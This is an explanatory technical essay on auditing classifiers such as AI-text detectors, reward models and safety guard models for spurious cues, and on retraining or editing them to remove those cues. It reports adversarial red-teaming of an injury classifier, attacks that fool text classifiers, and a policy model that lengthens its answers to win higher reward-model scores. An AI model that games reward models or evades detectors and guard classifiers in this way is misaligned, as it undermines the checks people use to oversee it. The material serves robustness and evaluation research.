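An earlier paper, *Feature-Level Insights into Artificial Text Detection with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kuznetsov, Kushnareva et al., 2025), looked for signs of machine writing in the same small Gemma model by training a separate classifier on features from the model's existing autoencoders. Gemma itself had never learned to detect AI text, so the results show which features predict machine writing, not which ones a deployed detector uses.

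They interpreted the features in two ways. They read the texts that activated each feature most strongly, and they also "steered" the model by adding the feature to its activations while it wrote:

$$x' = x + \lambda A_{\max} d_i .$$

Here $x$ is the original activation, $d_i$ the direction of feature $i$, $A_{\max}$ the feature's highest observed value, and $\lambda$ the strength of the change. GPT-4o then described how the writing had changed.

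The two interpretations sometimes differed completely. When the researchers read the texts that most activated feature 1416, they found scientific documents that had lost their formulas and symbols through parsing errors. According to GPT-4o, strengthening the same feature made the writing more philosophical and metaphorical. The first interpretation describes what activates the feature, while the second describes how it changes Gemma's writing. Only the first suggests an edit for testing a detector, which is to remove the formulas from a human-written text without changing the prose. If a classifier that uses this feature then scores the text differently, it is responding to parsing errors.

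Kuznetsov and colleagues also checked whether the features responded to artifacts of data collection. For example, human texts in COLING often have a comma directly after a line break, which the researchers attribute to how the dataset's creators processed the texts. Most of the important features did not respond strongly to such artifacts, but feature 14919, which is good at detecting text by the Bloom models, was among the most sensitive to these commas.

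The same accident appears in the later work. In the COLING classifier with adapted autoencoders, the strongest feature pointing to a human author was a comma after a line break or before the start of a sentence, which shifted the log-odds by an average of 1.56. The two analyses agree on a cue that an auditor can easily test, since a program can add or remove these commas without changing a word. But they use the same dataset, so they aren't independent evidence about human writing in general.

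### How much simple style counts explain

An auditor may also want to know how much of a detector's accuracy comes from obvious surface cues. *SV-Detect*, a detector by Vishnyakov and Gaintseva, compares a text's activations at each layer with a direction separating human and machine writing. A much simpler classifier that only counted cues such as long dashes and bold type reached an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.91, depending on the benchmark.

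The full detector scored 0.13 to 0.24 higher on the MIRAGE benchmark and 0.09 to 0.12 higher on the DetectRL benchmark. Vishnyakov and Gaintseva conclude that the activations contain information beyond the listed cues.

That is true, but the additional information may come from surface cues that they didn't list. To interpret the directions, they found the words in the model's vocabulary that best matched them. Words on the machine side included "color", "behaviors" and "favorable", while those on the human side included "analysed", "organise" and "programme". The difference looks partly like one of American versus British spelling, which their list of counts doesn't cover. One of the DetectRL sources, XSum, consists of BBC news articles, so the human texts may contain more British spelling.

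The researchers didn't test this explanation, but a program could easily do so by changing only the spelling of a text and measuring how much the score changes. The gap between the two classifiers is an upper limit on what the detector learned beyond surface style, since a longer list of counts would probably narrow the gap. The test texts also came from the same benchmarks as the training data, so the comparison doesn't show which signals would still work on other texts.

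### How to interpret a disagreement

Dugan and colleagues' detailed results include several kinds of disagreement. The table shows the predicted and measured effects on the log-odds. A positive number means removing the feature makes the text look more human. In the last two columns, 1 is a feature's typical value.

| Feature description | Predicted effect | Effect of rewriting | Change in this feature | Average change in others |
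|---|---|---|---|---|
| The word "paper" in a review | −0.22 | −0.23 | 1.04 | 0.04 |
| The word "is" after a subject | −0.30 | −0.91 | 0.94 | 0.18 |
| Full stops and apostrophes | +0.37 | −0.12 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| Common discourse or importance markers | +0.63 | +0.38 | 0.18 | 0.25 |

For "paper", the rewriter removed the feature and changed little else, and the two effects are almost equal, as they should be when the methods agree.

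The rewriter also removed "is", but the effect was three times as large as predicted. Off-target changes may explain the difference, because avoiding "is" often means rebuilding the sentence. Another possible explanation is that several internal features respond to the same word. The classifier combines features from four layers, so setting one to zero leaves the rest in place, while removing the word from the text affects all of them. A placebo edit that rebuilds the sentence but keeps "is" would help separate these explanations. The auditor could also set all the related features to zero together.

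In the third row, the rewriter hardly changed the feature, since it can't write normal prose without full stops. The result therefore doesn't show whether punctuation matters. Dugan and colleagues blame features like this for the weaker correlations on COLING. A program that edits only the punctuation would be a better test.

The fourth description is too broad to guide a precise edit. Such descriptions tend to cover every text that activates the feature but also many that don't. In the paper's example, a feature responds to "Tom" only after "Hello", but is described only as responding to "Tom". If the test texts contain "Tom" only after "Hello", the description still gets a perfect score. When the researchers informally checked some of their own descriptions, about half were nearly perfect and the rest were too broad to varying degrees. The auditor can check for this by writing several texts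 that fit the description and seeing which ones activate the feature.

When a classifier has backup cues, cleanly removing one cue barely changes its score. This can happen in the original neural detector, but not in a logistic regression whose other features stay fixed, because each feature adds its own amount to the log-odds.

Feature importance and rewriting can also appear to disagree if they are measured on different scales. Lowering the log-odds by 1 changes the probability from 0.62 to 0.38 if the log-odds start at 0.5, but only from 0.998 to 0.993 if they start at 6. An auditor comparing the two methods should use log-odds for both.

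If a probe detects a cue but neither ablation nor a clean rewrite changes the score, the classifier probably encodes the cue without using it. The probe may also have learned the wrong property, as happened with the evaluation-awareness probes that tracked the format of a prompt. An auditor should check what the probe detects before drawing conclusions about the classifier.

### Predictive features that people can't describe

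All these comparisons assume that someone can put the cue into words. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) give a reason to doubt this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. Adversarial examples are inputs with small changes that make a classifier give the wrong answer. Ilyas and colleagues argue that these changes often alter patterns that people can't see but that do predict the label. Many researchers had previously treated adversarial examples as accidents of training.

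They represent a feature as a function $f(x)$ and the label as $y = 1$ or $y = -1$. A feature is useful if it is correlated with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0 .$$

It is also robust if it remains useful after an adversary has made the worst allowed change $\delta$:

$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y f(x+\delta)\Bigr] \ge \gamma > 0 .$$

The word "you" in the library example illustrates these definitions. Let $y$ be 1 for abusive emails and −1 for the others, and let $f$ be 1 if an email contains "you" and −1 if it doesn't. If half the emails are abusive, and "you" occurs in 90% of the abusive emails and 10% of the others, the first average is 0.8, so the feature is useful. If a rewriter can always add or remove the word, the second average is −1, so the feature isn't robust.

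To test the theory, Ilyas and colleagues made tiny changes to images so that a classifier assigned them to a randomly chosen class, such as "cat" for a picture of a dog. They gave each image this apparently wrong label and trained a new classifier on the changed images. The new classifier labeled 63.3% of normal test images correctly, compared with 95.3% after ordinary training and about 10% for guessing. The tiny changes must have contained patterns that also help to classify normal images. In a harder version, every class had its own fixed wrong label, so the visible content consistently pointed to the wrong answer. Accuracy was still 43.7%.

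Classifiers trained on similar data learn the same patterns, which also explains why one adversarial example often fools several of them. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as models rely on such features, an explanation can't be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. For text, this would mean that a short, clear description of a cue might leave out part of what the classifier uses.

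The results for AI-text detectors are more encouraging. When Dugan and colleagues discarded every feature without a good description, the converted detector's AUROC on familiar texts fell only from 0.995 to 0.992. Features that people can understand are therefore enough for high accuracy on this task, although the original detector may still use others.

### Limits of the argument for text

Ilyas and colleagues experimented only on images, where, unlike in text, an adversary can alter every pixel too slightly for anyone to notice. *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* (2018) explains that attacks on text usually replace words or characters or paraphrase sentences, so a reader can see the difference. *HotFlip* (2017), which studied changes to single characters, notes that this makes adversarial examples in text harder to understand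 as a whole.

For text, $\Delta(x)$ has to be the set of rewrites that keep the correct label, and people disagree about which rewrites those are. A feature may be robust under one meaning check and fragile under a looser one, even if the feature is legitimate. For example, if the looser check accepts rewrites that remove the insults from an abusive email, the presence of insults no longer counts as robust.

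Some adversarial examples don't depend on a predictive feature. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge this, and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these examples "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots in one set of model weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) goes further and questions whether the fragile features are useful in their own right. It argues that if they were as useful as ordinary features, a model should be able to learn good general representations from them alone.

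A cue learned from the data should be more common in one class of the training texts, and other classifiers trained on similar data will often respond to it. If an auditor finds that a suspected cue is equally common in both classes and changes only one classifier's score, a bug in that classifier is more likely.

Even a predictive feature can be an accident of the dataset. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) distinguishes fragile features entangled with robust ones from fragile features that are independent artifacts of the dataset. The commas after line breaks in COLING are probably artifacts. Words such as "seem" may be closer to the entangled kind, because reviewers use them to express uncertainty. "Seem" occurs as a hedge in 59,993 human peer reviews and only 1,133 machine-written ones. The rewriter can remove the commas without changing anything a reader would care about,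 but removing "seem" can turn a tentative opinion into a firm one. To test the word alone, the rewriter has to replace it with another hedge.

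## Retraining on the rewrites and testing whether the cue is gone

If a cue causes a classifier's errors, retraining the classifier on data where the cue no longer predicts the label should remove those errors. Retraining therefore also tests whether the cue was the cause.

Ravuru and Srivastava used edits to confirm which cues BERT and RoBERTa relied on. They then grouped the training examples by label and by whether each cue was present, drew equal numbers from every group, and trained the classifiers further on the balanced data. Accuracy rose by up to 12.6 percentage points on HANS, a test by McCoy and colleagues that penalises reliance on shared words. In a sentiment task, they had found no sign that the classifiers used the suspected cues, and balancing those cues didn't help. Both results would be expected if the edits had correctly separated used cues from unused ones.

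A failed repair says less, because the retraining may simply have been too weak.

### Normalising or balancing the data

The easiest fix is to remove the cue before the classifier sees the text, as Voznyuk and Grabovoy did with line breaks. This works for cues that carry no meaning, but if the library replaced every "you" with "they", the classifier could no longer distinguish a threat against a librarian from a remark about someone else.

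Balancing keeps the word but can leave much of the data unused. Suppose the library has 1,000 abusive emails, 900 of them with "you", and 1,000 polite ones, 100 of them with "you". Making these four groups equal leaves only 100 emails in each, so 1,600 of the 2,000 go unused. Writing new polite emails with "you" and new abusive ones without it would remove the correlation between "you" and abuse while keeping all the originals.

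### Adding paired rewrites

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) adds rewrites to the training data of reward models. Its method, Crome, needs no list of suspected cues. A language model identifies the qualities that matter in an answer, such as factual accuracy, and rewrites answers to make one quality better or worse. The reward model learns to score the better version higher. Crome also attaches pairs of answers to an unrelated question. Neither answer helps with that question, so the two should score the same whatever their length or style.

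Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the two scores and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The training losses are

$$L_{\text{prefer}} = -\log \sigma(\Delta), \qquad L_{\text{tie}} = -\tfrac12\bigl[\log\sigma(\Delta)+\log\sigma(-\Delta)\bigr].$$

The tie loss is lowest, at 0.69, when $\Delta = 0$, and rises to 1.13 when $\Delta = 2$. A model that gave every answer the same score would minimise this loss. The preference loss prevents this, because it falls from 0.69 to 0.13 as the better answer's lead grows from 0 to 2.

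The table shows how often reward models based on Gemma 2 9B preferred the better answer. RRM is an earlier method that also adds artificial pairs. The last column comes from a benchmark that paraphrases the texts or adds irrelevant material.

| Training | Original texts | Altered texts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.6% | 60.0% |
| RRM | 82.5% | 64.7% |
| Crome | 85.2% | 67.9% |

Crome beat ordinary training by 7.9 points on the altered texts, but it was also 4.5 points better on the originals. More than half of the gain may therefore come from better general accuracy rather than resistance to rewording. Crome also did worse than RRM on difficult chat comparisons, at 68.8% against 72.0%.

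Srivastava and colleagues also tried plain paraphrases as tied pairs. Every kind of tied pair worked better than none, but paraphrases weren't the best kind on either benchmark. One reason they give is that a paraphrase can accidentally change the content, which makes the tie label wrong.

### Rewriting the training data

Yang, Prenkaj and Kasneci (2024), in *RAZOR*, replaced suspicious training texts instead of adding to them. They summarised each text $d$ as a vector $g(d)$ that records which words occur where, with more weight on distinctive words. If $D'$ is the set of texts with a different label, the shortcut score is

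$$\gamma(d) = 1-\frac{1}{|D'|}\sum_{d'\in D'}\cos\bigl(g(d),g(d')\bigr).$$

A high score means the text's surface looks unlike the other class. GPT-3.5 wrote several new versions of each of the highest-scoring texts, and a second query checked that the label still applied. The lowest-scoring version replaced the original, and the process repeated.

The main test was FEVER, in which a classifier decides whether evidence supports or refutes a claim. Refuted claims often contain "not", so the word alone helps predict the label. The adversarial test set removes such shortcuts. CrossAug, an older method, adds negated claims and altered evidence to the training data.

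| Training data for BERT | Ordinary test | Adversarial test |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 87.9% | 64.1% |
| CrossAug | 90.3% | 63.6% |
| RAZOR | 88.7% | 66.7% |

CrossAug gave BERT the best score on the ordinary test but did not improve its score on the adversarial test. RAZOR raised the adversarial score modestly, from 64.1% to 66.7%, and the reported margins for those two figures overlap. After retraining with RAZOR, BERT still scored 22 points lower on the adversarial test than on the ordinary one, compared with 24 points lower before.

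The repair was also incomplete. In a sample of 500 claims, rewriting removed only 36% to 40% of the uses of "no" and "not". The shortcut remains if negation is still more common in refuted claims, which these percentages don't measure directly.

RAZOR included something close to a placebo control. When the researchers used the same rewriter but compared texts by the classifier's own embeddings, accuracy was lower, so GPT-3.5's involvement alone doesn't explain the result. However, they made this comparison on the ordinary test, where relying on shortcuts still raises accuracy.

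In natural language inference, BERT's accuracy rose most when it was trained on one dataset and tested on another, from 70.2% to 74.1%. The paper reports this as a gain of 5.63 points, but 5.63% is the relative increase.

### Correcting the score

An auditor who can't retrain the whole classifier may still be able to edit its last step. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, did this for reward models whose score is $r = w\cdot h + b$, where $h$ is the model's final activations. For a feature such as length, they estimated the direction $C$ in which the activations change with it, then reduced the weight on that direction:

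$$w' = w-\lambda\,\frac{w\cdot C}{C\cdot C}\,C .$$

Setting $\lambda = 1$ makes $w'\cdot C = 0$, so moving along $C$ no longer changes the score. For each feature, they chose the $\lambda$ that gave the largest change while keeping the loss of ordinary accuracy within a fixed limit.

To learn how the model represents each feature, the researchers used controlled rewrites, such as longer and shorter versions of an answer. A separate term in the training captured what all the rewrites had in common, so that the rewriter's habits wouldn't be mistaken for features such as length or confidence.

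These are average accuracies for five reward models on three tests of bias:

| Reward models | RM-Bench-Hard | Arena-StyleConflict | JudgeBiasBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 52.5% | 32.8% | 67.0% |
| Fine-tuned with the paired rewrites | 54.5% | 37.0% | 70.5% |
| Edited, several features at once | 60.8% | 50.8% | 73.9% |

Fine-tuning with the rewrites helped less than editing, and it made one of the five models worse on two of the tests. Editing raised scores by 18 points on Arena-StyleConflict, where choosing between two answers at random would score 50%. On average, the edit stopped the models from favouring the wrong answer there but didn't enable them to recognise the right one.

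The edit also helped when Liu and colleagues trained a small language model to get high scores from one of the reward models. Its answers grew from 274 to 331 words with the original scores, but only to 285 with the edited ones. Another model rated the shorter answers slightly higher for quality (4.53 against 4.29 out of 10). The edit did not change the quality of a second language model's answers.

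### Changing the training objective

A guard model normally learns to predict one word, "safe" or "unsafe", and any cue that predicts the word will do. LLaDA-Guard, the guard model in *Safety Reconstructed*, has to account for the whole text. It hides about 15% of the words, predicts them once on the assumption that the text is safe and once on the assumption that it is unsafe, and compares the results:

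$$s = \log p(x\mid\text{unsafe})-\log p(x\mid\text{safe}).$$

A positive $s$ means "unsafe" explains the text better. One alarming phrase can still raise the score, but the rest of the text also affects it.

Across six test sets, LLaDA-Guard's average F1 was 84.9%, almost the same as WildGuard's 84.8% and above Qwen3Guard's 82.8%. Qwen3Guard was better at ranking texts by risk. On harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a mosquito, LLaDA-Guard was right 87.9% of the time, against 77.0% for WildGuard and 80.2% for Qwen3Guard. LLaDA-Guard flagged none of the NotInject prompts.

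These guards differ in their data and underlying models as well as their objectives. To isolate the objective, the researchers asked LLaDA-Guard for a one-word verdict using the same weights, and its F1 was about four points lower on average. But LLaDA-Guard had been trained to reconstruct texts, so a version trained to give verdicts might have done better.

A more direct test changed the user's prompt from safe to unsafe while keeping the same safe answer. The share of answers flagged rose by 6 percentage points for LLaDA-Guard, 31 for WildGuard and 42 for Qwen3Guard. It rose by less than one point for ShieldGemma and NemoGuard, which use a separate template for judging answers. For this cue, changing the input worked better than changing the objective.

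### An early attempt with paraphrases

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, retrained a classifier on its own failures over three rounds. The classifier had to reject story continuations in which a character gets hurt. People first wrote continuations that described an injury but that the classifier missed. GPT-3 then paraphrased these, and the researchers kept the paraphrases that the classifier also missed. In the last round, people rewrote texts with a tool that highlighted words that influenced the classifier and suggested replacements.

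After the three rounds of retraining, the average time to find a new failure had roughly doubled, from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. On randomly sampled stories, however, the classifier missed 2 of 2,447 injurious continuations both before and after retraining. It missed so few at the start that this test could hardly have detected an improvement. The strict threshold that kept misses low also made the classifier reject about a quarter of harmless continuations.

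Ziegler, posting as dmz (2022), later gave a less favourable account in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*. A colleague had needed only about 40 minutes to construct an obvious failure, in which a character dies violently. Ziegler also suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier learning to detect signs of the attack texts and applying a stricter standard only to texts with those signs.

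### Repairs that only look successful

The same thing can happen with any rewriter. If one language model writes all the library's new polite emails, the classifier may learn that this model's style means "polite". Using the rewriter equally for both labels removes that association. The retest can still favour some classifiers if its texts carry a model's style. *BELLS-O* (2026), a comparison of systems that supervise language models, checked for this using test prompts generated by a Mistral model and paraphrased by another model. Most systems did slightly better on these than on other prompts, by a median of 2.8 points. The systems built on Mistral models showed no sign of a special advantage, with similar gains of 1.2 to 4.9 points.

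A repair can also overcorrect. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested reward models on school mathematics problems, using correct answers of about 171 words, padded correct answers of about 477, and wrong answers of about 184. An older model favoured the padded answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, penalised padding so much that they more often preferred a wrong answer to a long correct one. Removing a single direction from the activations reduced both errors, but it did not work well against biases towards flattery of the user or particular models' styles. Fein and colleagues think such biases are entangled with quality and with each other, so a correction along one direction may redirect them instead of removing them.

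Finally, a classifier can become consistent by hardly ever using one of its labels. ShieldGemma 27B correctly classified 98.0% of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, more than any other guard in *Safety Reconstructed*, but its average F1 was 35.7% because it missed so much unsafe text. Training a guard to score all paraphrases alike could have the same result.

### A retest protocol

1. Train a placebo version. It gets the same number of rewrites from the same rewriter, but "you" stays as strongly linked to abuse as before. Only the improvement beyond this version supports the diagnosis.
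2. Use new texts and a fresh rewriter from another developer, with some edits by people.
3. Break the link in the test set, since ordinary held-out texts can preserve it, as *Style or Content?* (2026) points out.
4. Hold out some cues. The library could leave commands such as "explain this charge" out of the repair, since they also address the reader, and should retest every other cue on its original list.
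5. Change the meaning. Adding an insult to a polite email should raise the score, and removing one from an abusive email should lower it.
6. Run the paraphrase loop again on the repaired classifier.

For step 3, *Style or Content?* has a measure of how far content and style labels overlap, which also works for a cue $N$ and a label $T$:

$$\alpha = 1-\frac{I(N;T)}{H(T)},$$

where $I$ is mutual information and $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the label. If half the emails are abusive and "you" occurs in 90% of those and 10% of the others, $\alpha$ is 0.47. It reaches 1 when the word is equally common in both classes, which is the value to aim for. Reversing the link gives 0.47 again, so the auditor should report its direction as well.

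The invented results below show how to use the retest to tell a real repair of the library's classifier from three false ones. The first three rows give each cue's average effect on the score.

| Test | Before repair | Real repair | Learned the rewriter's style | Switched cues | Low scores for everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You", first rewriter | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| "You", fresh rewriter | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
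| Exclamation mark | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| Rise after adding an insult | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.01 |

All four repairs pass the first test, which is the one an auditor would be most likely to run.

A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't prove that the cue is gone. The auditor should decide in advance how large an effect is tolerable, say 0.025, and require the whole confidence interval to lie below it. With 200 pairs and a standard deviation of 0.15, an estimated effect of 0.01 would have an upper limit of about 0.03, so the repair would fail the test. About 900 pairs would bring the upper limit down to 0.02.

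After the injury project, Ziegler advised retraining much more often, on small batches of new failures, so that people couldn't keep repeating one tactic. Each round needs fresh test texts, and so does any cue found by the search.
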